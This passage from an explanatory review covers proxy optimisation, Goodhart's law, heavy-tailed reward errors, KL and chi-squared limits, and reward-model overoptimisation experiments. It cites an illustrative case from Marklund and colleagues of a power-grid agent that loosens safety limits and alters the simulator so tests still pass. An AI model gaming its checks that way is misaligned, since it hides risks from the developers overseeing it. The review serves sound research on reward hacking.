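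(1 − p) / 2 if action 1 is good, and p / 2 if it is bad.

A pessimist sets p = 0 and loses 1/2 if action 1 is good. Choosing by coin flip loses 1/4 whether or not action 1 is good, and no rule based on the log alone can guarantee a smaller loss. Steier similarly reports that when the log does not cover the situations a better policy would reach, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, and recommends not deploying a new policy when coverage is poor.

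### Paying for exploration

In Yu's example, trying action 1 once reveals which world is real and reduces the loss to zero. In practice, outcomes vary, so a company usually has to try an action many times.

Suppose a website's usual choice gets clicks on 10% of views, and ten untested alternatives would average 6%. The website shows a random alternative on a small share of its views:

| Share of views used to explore | Records per alternative, per million views | Clicks lost per million views |
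|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Collecting 1,000 records loses the website 0.4% of its clicks and gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points for an alternative with a 10% click rate. This loss seems worthwhile, especially since the company can reuse the records for later questions, as Bing did.

Exploring sequences of choices takes more runs than exploring single choices. With ten options at each of five steps, an agent choosing at random will follow any particular sequence once in 100,000 runs on average. Better methods steer the agent towards situations it has rarely visited. Steier reports that collecting data that will work for any later choice of reward takes about S times as many runs as learning to maximise one known reward, where S is the number of situations.

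In other fields, randomising decisions to collect better data can harm people who may not have agreed to the risk. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, and a hospital can't randomly withhold a treatment known to work.

A court can, however, randomise whether judges see an algorithm's recommendation. D'Amour discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on what such studies can establish. Despite selective labels, researchers can estimate the difference between systems used during the experiment, such as judges with and without the recommendation. They can give only bounds for an algorithm that ran entirely offline.

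When exploring is too risky, an analyst could ask experts what would have happened under a different action. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which opinions to buy on a limited budget, from sources such as clinicians or language models. The method uses the opinions only to improve the model inside a doubly robust estimator, so a biased expert makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Compared with using no opinions, it reduced mean squared error by about 21% in a simulated clinical problem and 11% in an education problem with opinions from language models.

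Adding biased expert opinions can increase the error where the log already has many records of an action. If the old policy never took an action, there are no real outcomes to correct the experts' mistakes, so Xiang and colleagues still have to assume that the old policy sometimes took each action the new policy would take.

### A perfect estimate of the wrong outcome

Even with exploration and better estimators, we can estimate a new policy's effect only on outcomes that the log records.

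In criminal justice, the log might contain arrests, but the court cares about crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes research suggesting that the difference between arrests and offending is not random. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents may be arrested more often for the same behaviour. An algorithm that perfectly predicted arrests would then overstate the risk of releasing those residents. Randomly releasing defendants would fill in the missing arrest records but would not correct this error.

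Kleinberg and colleagues also stress the need to specify which consequences of a decision count. A judge may care about the kind of crime a defendant might commit, or the harm jail does to the defendant's family. An algorithm could outperform the judge at preventing missed court dates and still make decisions the judge would have good reason to reject.

The same applies to a platform whose log contains only clicks. A perfect off-policy estimate for the clickbait change in the introduction would be 3 extra clicks per user per week, which leaves out the 5% of users the company would lose.

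## Mathematical results on maximising a proxy

Even if a company could estimate clicks perfectly for every policy, the policy with the most clicks might be a bad one. Several researchers have tried to prove when this happens. They assume something about how the proxy differs from the true objective, then work out how maximising the proxy affects the objective. The assumptions are hard to check when nobody can observe the objective, and different assumptions lead to opposite conclusions.

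### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any measure that becomes a target, so it covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the objective plus some error, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
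- Extremal: a relation that holds in the ordinary range fails at the extremes. Wind speed changes with height in one way near the ground and in another way higher up, so measurements from low altitudes mislead anyone choosing a very high site.
- Causal: acting on the proxy does not act on the objective. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the grades without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the proxy with aims of their own. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

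The clickbait change in the introduction is a causal failure, because the company raised clicks in a way that did not improve retention. Regressional and extremal failures are the easiest to analyse, because they can happen without such an intervention, when somebody just picks the highest-scoring option from a list.

### The best of 100 options

Suppose each option has a true value V, and the proxy is

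M = V + X,

where the error X is independent of V. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Value and error contribute equally to the variation in M, so on average half of any score is value and half is luck.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5. The proxy M has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 100 options has an average M of about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Its true value V averages half of that, or about 1.8. A designer who could see V directly would choose an option with an average V of about 2.5.

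The drop from 3.5 to 1.8 is the optimiser's curse, the same effect as the winner's curse in launch decisions. It occurs even though every estimate is unbiased.

If all the errors have the same variance, the designer can correct the forecast by halving every score, which leaves the choice unchanged. The correction can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. An option that scores 4 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 4 / (1 + 3) = 1, while one that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5, so the designer should choose the second option despite its lower score.

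The optimiser's curse causes disappointment, but it does not make maximising harmful. In this example, the chosen option keeps improving as the list gets longer, and the one chosen from 10,000 is worth 2.7 on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal errors, the correlation between M and V among the top-scoring options shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly.

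### When the errors have heavy tails

Now suppose that one option in 1,000 also triggers a scoring bug that adds between 100 and 10,000 points, regardless of the option's value. If the list contains any such options, the one that gains the most points from the bug will win.

| Options on the list | Value of the winner, normal errors only | Value of the winner with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
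| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Choosing by score works well with a short list, which probably contains no buggy options. A list of 10,000 almost certainly contains some, and choosing by score is then no better than choosing at random.

Heavy-tailed errors produce such outliers at every scale. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. A power law, such as one where this probability shrinks like x^(−3), has a heavy tail, but a normal distribution does not.

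*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for the case where the true value V and the error X are independent. If the error has a heavy tail that meets some further regularity conditions, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average value of the selected options approaches that of a random option as the minimum proxy score for selection rises. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options instead grows without limit.

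An exponential error gives an intermediate result. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give V an upper limit and find that, with this error, the average V rises as selection gets stronger and then stays flat, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. With a power-law error, the average rises and then falls back towards that of a random option. They call this fall a strong Goodhart's law because further selection does harm.

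A suggested rough limit for the power-law case is that a designer should keep at least about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between M and V. For ρ = 0.9 that is the top 48%, and for ρ = 0.99 it is the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures assume that V has an upper limit. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both V and the error power-law tails, with V's the thinner of the two, the harm in their example began only at around the top one in four million. If V has the thicker tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the extremes, because a huge score is more likely to come from a huge value than from a huge error.

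### Why a limit on KL divergence may not help

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving far from the model they started with. They measure the distance by KL divergence:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a)),

where π₀ is the starting policy, π the new one, and the sum runs over possible answers a. The unit is the nat. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Training then maximises the average score minus β × D, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that the reward model is accurate for answers like those of the starting model.

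Suppose the starting model gives some odd answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points. A new policy gives it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 points, but its divergence is only

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.08 nats.

For comparison, drawing two answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the higher score gives a divergence of 0.19 nats.

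Kwa and colleagues prove that a heavy-tailed score always leaves room for this. Their construction gives a total probability of c/t to answers that score above t. The average score then rises by at least about c, however large t is, and the divergence is roughly

(c/t) × ln(c / (t × Pr(M > t))).

If Pr(M > t) = t^(−3) and c is 10, the divergence falls from 0.16 nats at t = 1,000 to 0.0025 nats at t = 100,000. For a normal distribution with variance 1, raising the average score by 10 takes at least 10²/2 = 50 nats, which is reached by shifting the whole distribution.

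If the proxy's errors have heavy tails and the true value does not, some policies stay arbitrarily close to the starting model and score arbitrarily high on the proxy, but are no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy has only failed to improve.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a fixed β, training would increase both the score and the divergence, so the true value could rise too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence fixed. The best way to raise the score further may then be to make rare errors more extreme while letting ordinary answers get worse.

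The paper also examined the tails of two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts from a language model looked roughly normal. The next step was a search for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13 nats, a very small gain for such a large divergence. The search did not cover every possible text, and a light tail in the scores suggests but does not prove a light tail in the errors.

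### When the error depends on the value

Kwa and colleagues showed that overoptimisation cannot occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of value. Other researchers have observed it in reward models, however, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there are not independent of value. For example, whatever an answer does to exploit a flaw in the reward model may also make the answer bad.

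They give an example with light tails in which the proxy is unbiased at every level of V. The value V is normal with variance 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other options have no error. The highest scores then come from mediocre options with large errors, so the average value can't keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre options those nearest the top of the range reach a high score most easily, but either way the gain stops.)

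El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of V but has a thicker tail where V is lower. As the designer demands higher scores, the average value of the chosen options falls without limit. The usual checks on a proxy, such as its average error and correlation with the objective, would not reveal this.

Dependence can also arise because a system changes the people who use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to want whatever they have been shown. The proxy was the satisfaction predicted by a model that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. But the algorithm with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. They call the result suggestive, since they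 chose the model and its parameters themselves.

### What the proxy leaves out

Under certain assumptions, maximising a proxy that depends on only some of the relevant features can be arbitrarily bad. This is a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, described in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024). *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) connects the result to the optimal use of resources, where anything missing from the objective may get none.

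Suppose, for example, that a team divides 100 hours between a feature that the proxy counts (a hours) and one that it omits (b hours), and the true value is ln a + ln b. With 20 hours on the counted feature and 80 on the other, the value is 7.4. Moving hours to the counted feature raises the value at first, to 7.8 at an even split. Moving more hours then lowers it, to 4.6 when the split is 99 and 1, and it falls without limit as b approaches zero.

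The harm is unlimited only because the omitted feature is indispensable. If the true value were √a + √b, spending all the hours on the counted feature would lower it only from 13.4 to 10. If the two features did not compete for the same hours, raising one would not necessarily reduce the other.

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues asked when a proxy is unhackable, meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. According to Karwowski and colleagues, they proved that no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable, whatever the environment and the true objective. (A trivial proxy would be one that gives every policy the same score.)

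Even a proxy that puts every action in the right order can fail this test:

| Policy | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 1.2 |
| Always C | 2 | 2 |
| C 55% of the time, A 45% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Switching from the mixture to "always B" raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true value by 0.1, so the proxy is hackable. But "always C" has both the highest proxy score and the highest true value. Unhackability is a very strict requirement, and a proxy that fails it may still be safe to maximise.

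### Stopping before the objective falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the true objective rises and then falls as optimisation pressure on a proxy increases. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with random true objectives and proxies at varying distances from them. They trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure. The true objective fell after its peak in 19.3% of experiments. That figure depends on how they sampled environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

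They explain the fall geometrically. A policy can be written as a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies. The possible policies form a many-sided solid, and maximising a proxy means moving through the solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

Suppose there are just two frequencies, x and y. Neither can be negative, and 2x + y can't exceed 10. The true objective is x + y and the proxy is x.

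| Stage | x | y | Proxy | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Reaches the boundary | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Maximum of the proxy | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At first the policy can raise x without changing y. Once it reaches the boundary, it can raise x further only by lowering y by twice as much, so the true objective falls.

The proxy and the true objective point in directions 45° apart here. If a designer knows that the angle between them is at most θ, Karwowski and colleagues prove that it is safe to continue as long as

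gain in proxy / distance moved ≥ sin θ × length of the proxy's weights.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.71. The gain per unit of distance is 1 before the boundary and 0.45 along it, so the designer stops at the boundary, where the true objective peaks.

The rule protects against every objective within the angle, although this protection is unnecessary for most of them. If the true objective were x + 0.2y, continuing would raise it from 4.4 to 5, but a designer who knew only that the angle was at most 45° would still stop. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule always prevented the fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates the angle.

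### Proxies that correlate under a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues, who ran the traffic simulation in the introduction, assume instead that the proxy correlates with the true objective under a reference policy, such as ordinary driving. Rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy, and write r for their correlation. Then

M = r × V + √(1 − r²) × W,

where W is an error with variance 1 that is uncorrelated with V. When a new policy raises the average of M, the increase may come from V or from W. To limit the part that comes from W, they use the chi-squared divergence:

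χ² = Σ (π − π₀)² / π₀,

where π and π₀ now stand for how often the new policy and the reference policy reach each combination of situation and action. The average of W can't rise by more than √χ², so under the new policy

average V ≥ (average M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

With r = 0.9 and χ² = 0.25, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations raises the true objective by at least 0.2.

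KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because it can stay small even when a very rare answer becomes far more common. The policy that gave an odd answer 1% of the time had a KL divergence of 0.08 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 0.01² / 0.000001 = 100. With r = 0.9, errors alone could raise the proxy by 4.4 standard deviations, so a rise of 4 could be entirely due to error.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations the policies reach, whereas the usual penalty compares the policies' choices within each situation. A driver who makes one unusual turn in 1,000 has hardly changed her choices, but if that turn takes her off the road, every later situation is different. Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence would have the same weakness with heavy tails if it were applied to situations.

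A designer can estimate r by measuring the true objective on a sample of the reference policy's actions. But if the new policy does something the reference policy never does, χ² is infinite and the result guarantees nothing. Estimates from logged data have the same missing-support problem.

### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain for a very capable AI system to maximise it safely. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment.

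Their definition of catastrophe uses two reference values. The higher one is the best expected result from a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with random, untrained controls would just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The lower one is the best expected result from a system that knows its environment thoroughly but maximises an objective unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such a system might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

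*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same researchers, adds degrees of catastrophe. The higher value is the value if nobody deploys the system, and the lower value comes from a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In a toy grid world these values are about 7.8 and 0, so a system that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the difference. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm but undoes almost none of the difference.

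To avoid catastrophe on average, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true objective:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(T ‖ B).

T is the threshold, and B is the lower reference value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities T and B. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable system could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances.

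Suppose T is 0.5 and B is 0.01, which makes D about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least 290 gigabytes.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Naming one safe outcome is not enough if the system can't reach it, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives. For a software agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes of data and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

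One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for a power grid, and whose objective is based on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. This leaves the grid open to a catastrophic blackout, but the agent alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that made random changes would probably not get any of them accepted.

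The bound makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. A system that learned that a ten-hour blackout is bad would then learn nothing about an eleven-hour one. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into categories whose members all have the same value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching a category. They argue that p would still be tiny if similar outcomes are equally attainable.

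This argument is less convincing for broad categories. A capable system might nearly always be able to keep the power on, even though it could not produce an exact sequence of sensor readings. If the designer's preferences depended mainly on a few such categories, p could be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. Whether human preferences are that simple is an open question.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designer can provide, optimising some proxy to some degree beats the best uninformed policies, as long as some of those policies are truly better than others. They limit optimisation with a KL penalty that keeps the system close to the uninformed policies. The result holds even with heavy tails, because there are finitely many outcomes and the designer may choose the proxy. But the theorem doesn't identify which proxy to use or how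 much to optimise it, and too much optimisation could still be catastrophic.

### Which results apply in practice

| Result | Type of claim | What a designer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Depends on the assumed distribution of errors | How thick the tails are, and whether errors depend on value |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Skalse and colleagues | Harm is possible | What the proxy omits or misjudges |
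| Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule | Worst case among objectives within an angle | The largest possible angle |
| Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Worst case among objectives with a given correlation | The correlation under the reference policy |
| Marklund and colleagues' information bound | Average over assumed objectives and environments | How rare and how attainable safe outcomes are |

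A worst-case result can justify caution, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is. Results based on error distributions could in principle give probabilities, but they depend on the most extreme errors, which a sample of ordinary cases rarely contains. The bug in the earlier example affects one option in 1,000, so a designer who checked 100 options at random would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

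All of these results also treat the proxy as fixed, whereas developers can update it during training. In the example with 100 options, suppose the designer scores every option a second time and picks the one with the highest average score. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the value of the chosen option rises from 1.8 to 2.0. If the second scores have the same errors as the first, the value stays at 1.8.

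Updating could also weaken the information bound. Much of the required information is about outcomes that will turn out to be unattainable. A designer who could wait to see which outcomes were attainable would only have to judge those, so the factor 1/p might largely disappear. Marklund and colleagues expect that feedback during deployment and questions from the system would reduce the information needed, but they leave the proof to future work. Karwowski and colleagues similarly suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to collect more information about the objective.

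Fixing flaws one at a time may not be enough if optimisation also gets stronger. Suppose developers remove half of the scoring bugs, so that one option in 2,000 triggers one. The highest-scoring of 1,000 options is then worth 1.39 instead of 0.84. The highest-scoring of 10,000 is still worth almost nothing, because a list that long almost certainly includes an option that triggers one of the remaining bugs.

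Updating also requires someone to notice the failure in time. The power grid agent altered the simulator that its developers would have used to find the problem, so the blackout might be their first clear evidence of it.

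## Reward-model experiments with a simulated true objective

The results in the previous section depend on how a proxy's errors are distributed, which developers usually can't observe. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by choosing a true objective that a computer can calculate. They then optimise a policy for an imperfect proxy and record both the proxy score and the true score during optimisation.

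### The gold-model design

To train a reward model, developers usually collect pairs of answers, ask people which is better, and fit a model that gives the better one a higher score. Under the standard Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people choose answer 1 over answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A difference of one point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

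To see when optimising this score starts to do harm, developers would need people to rate new answers at many stages of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a second, larger reward model, which they called the "gold" model. The experiment had three steps:

1. Generate pairs of answers from the starting policy, and label the one with the higher gold score as better.
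2. Train a smaller proxy reward model on these labels.
3. Optimise the policy for the proxy score, and record the gold score as well.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. All the models came from the GPT-3 family and were small by current standards.

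The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

### How the gold score rises and falls

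Results for single prompts are erratic, but the averages follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n, the average gain in gold score was close to

R(d) = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The KL divergence follows directly from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n.

At n = 100, the KL divergence is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.6 nats. The gain peaks at d = α / (2β), where it equals α² / (4β), and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large.

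As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples, and the true objective peaks at about n = 147. Beyond that point, the proxy score keeps rising while the true objective falls, which is called overoptimisation.

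Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold scores well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, in many small steps that make high-scoring answers more likely. The curve that fitted best was

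R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d),

which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls more slowly after the peak. If both methods peaked at 10 nats, the best-of-n curve would return to zero at 40 nats and the reinforcement learning curve at about 74.

OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. This isn't a safe limit for other methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. It does so partly because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

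A penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true objective. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

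If the proxy's errors had been normal and independent of the true value, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, as in the earlier example with 100 options, instead of falling. Gao and colleagues suspect that the proxies failed on answers unlike those in their training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range of lengths, so a reward model learns to score length highly. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than readers want.

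### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and were harder to overoptimise. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β decreased steadily with proxy size. A team could therefore fit the curve to a few small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one.

More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

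Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not appear to exploit the flawed proxy sooner. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score. This is weak evidence about current systems because the comparison covered only two sizes, both small.

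The curves also give a rough estimate of the benefit of updating the proxy during training. Suppose developers train a new reward model k times and move the policy a distance of d/k each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β × ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β × ln d) + β × d × ln k.

The last term is the benefit of updating. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once each step becomes too short.

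### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(min{ln M, K}).

They derive it from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true value drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing their values or the next prompt. The gain Δ over a starting policy that knows nothing about the values then satisfies

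Δ ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The first uses only the divergence. A standard inequality gives, for any positive t,

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the same relation as in the previous section, where a gain of 10 standard deviations took 50 nats.

The second bound uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those yields the mean value on average. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact value of every response in them, the developer could do no better than choose the best of about 2pM normal draws, which on average is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

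To show that a developer can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. With M = 300,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 774 responses. The developer then picks the highest-ranked relevant response, or the highest in a random subset if K is small. Since ln √M is half of ln M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M is large. Random errors in the labels do not change the growth rate, because each response appears in many comparisons.

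The logarithm means that extra data soon brings little benefit. Raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 multiplies the attainable gain by

√(ln 300,000 / ln 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) = 1.25,

so a hundred times as many comparisons add about 25%. Another 25% would take about 420 million comparisons. The sensible limit on divergence grows just as slowly, from about 8.0 nats to 12.6. These figures ignore p. If only one response in 100 were relevant to a given prompt, the upper bound would rise by about 45% instead.

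Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The table gives the fit for the smallest proxy:

| Peak gain grows with | Share of variation explained (R²) |
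|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for this proxy they can't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. For the two larger proxies with error-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. Each fit used ten trained models and included a constant that the theoretical formula lacks, so the 25% is derived from the formula, not measured.

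The experiments covered best-of-n and a method that reweights existing answers by their proxy score, but not policies trained by reinforcement learning. The theory also explains the levelling-off of gains better than it explains their fall. Aouad and colleagues reach the bound with a proxy equal to the average true value given the comparisons. Maximising such a proxy never lowers the expected true value, so the falls that Gao and colleagues observed must come from reward models that make worse use of their data.

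### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good policy?

A developer choosing between reward models usually has no gold score, so many use benchmarks that test whether a model ranks known good answers above bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

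One study used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on tests that included mathematics and programming. A reward model's score on a separate benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers it selected.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train policies, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, which averaged around 60 on the tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had been built from a different language model than the policy. Performance also dropped when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so their results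 don't show what would have happened with further optimisation.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on an earlier benchmark, the original RewardBench, correlated with worse policies after training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If all the answers a policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, training has little reason to favour any of them. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true objective by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

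V^(−1/3),

where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the starting policy's answers. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true objective and trained five proxies on its judgements. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The sixth proxy ranked answers with 100% accuracy, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than proxies that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's own answers correctly.

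| Property of the reward model | Correlation with true gain after one pass through the prompts |
|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other answers | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations depend heavily on the artificial sixth model, and six models is a small sample. Razin and colleagues do not claim that accuracy is harmful. Early in training, optimising one proxy worked better than optimising the true objective, because the proxy's scores were more spread out. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy score but not the largest rise in true score, because it was inaccurate.

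Variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one language model may work badly for another. A public ranking of reward models can't take this into account. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

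Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another answer 9, 2 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, 4 against 3, but a rule that uses the lowest score would choose the first. Disagreement suggests that at least one reward model is wrong, and optimisation tends to find answers like the second.

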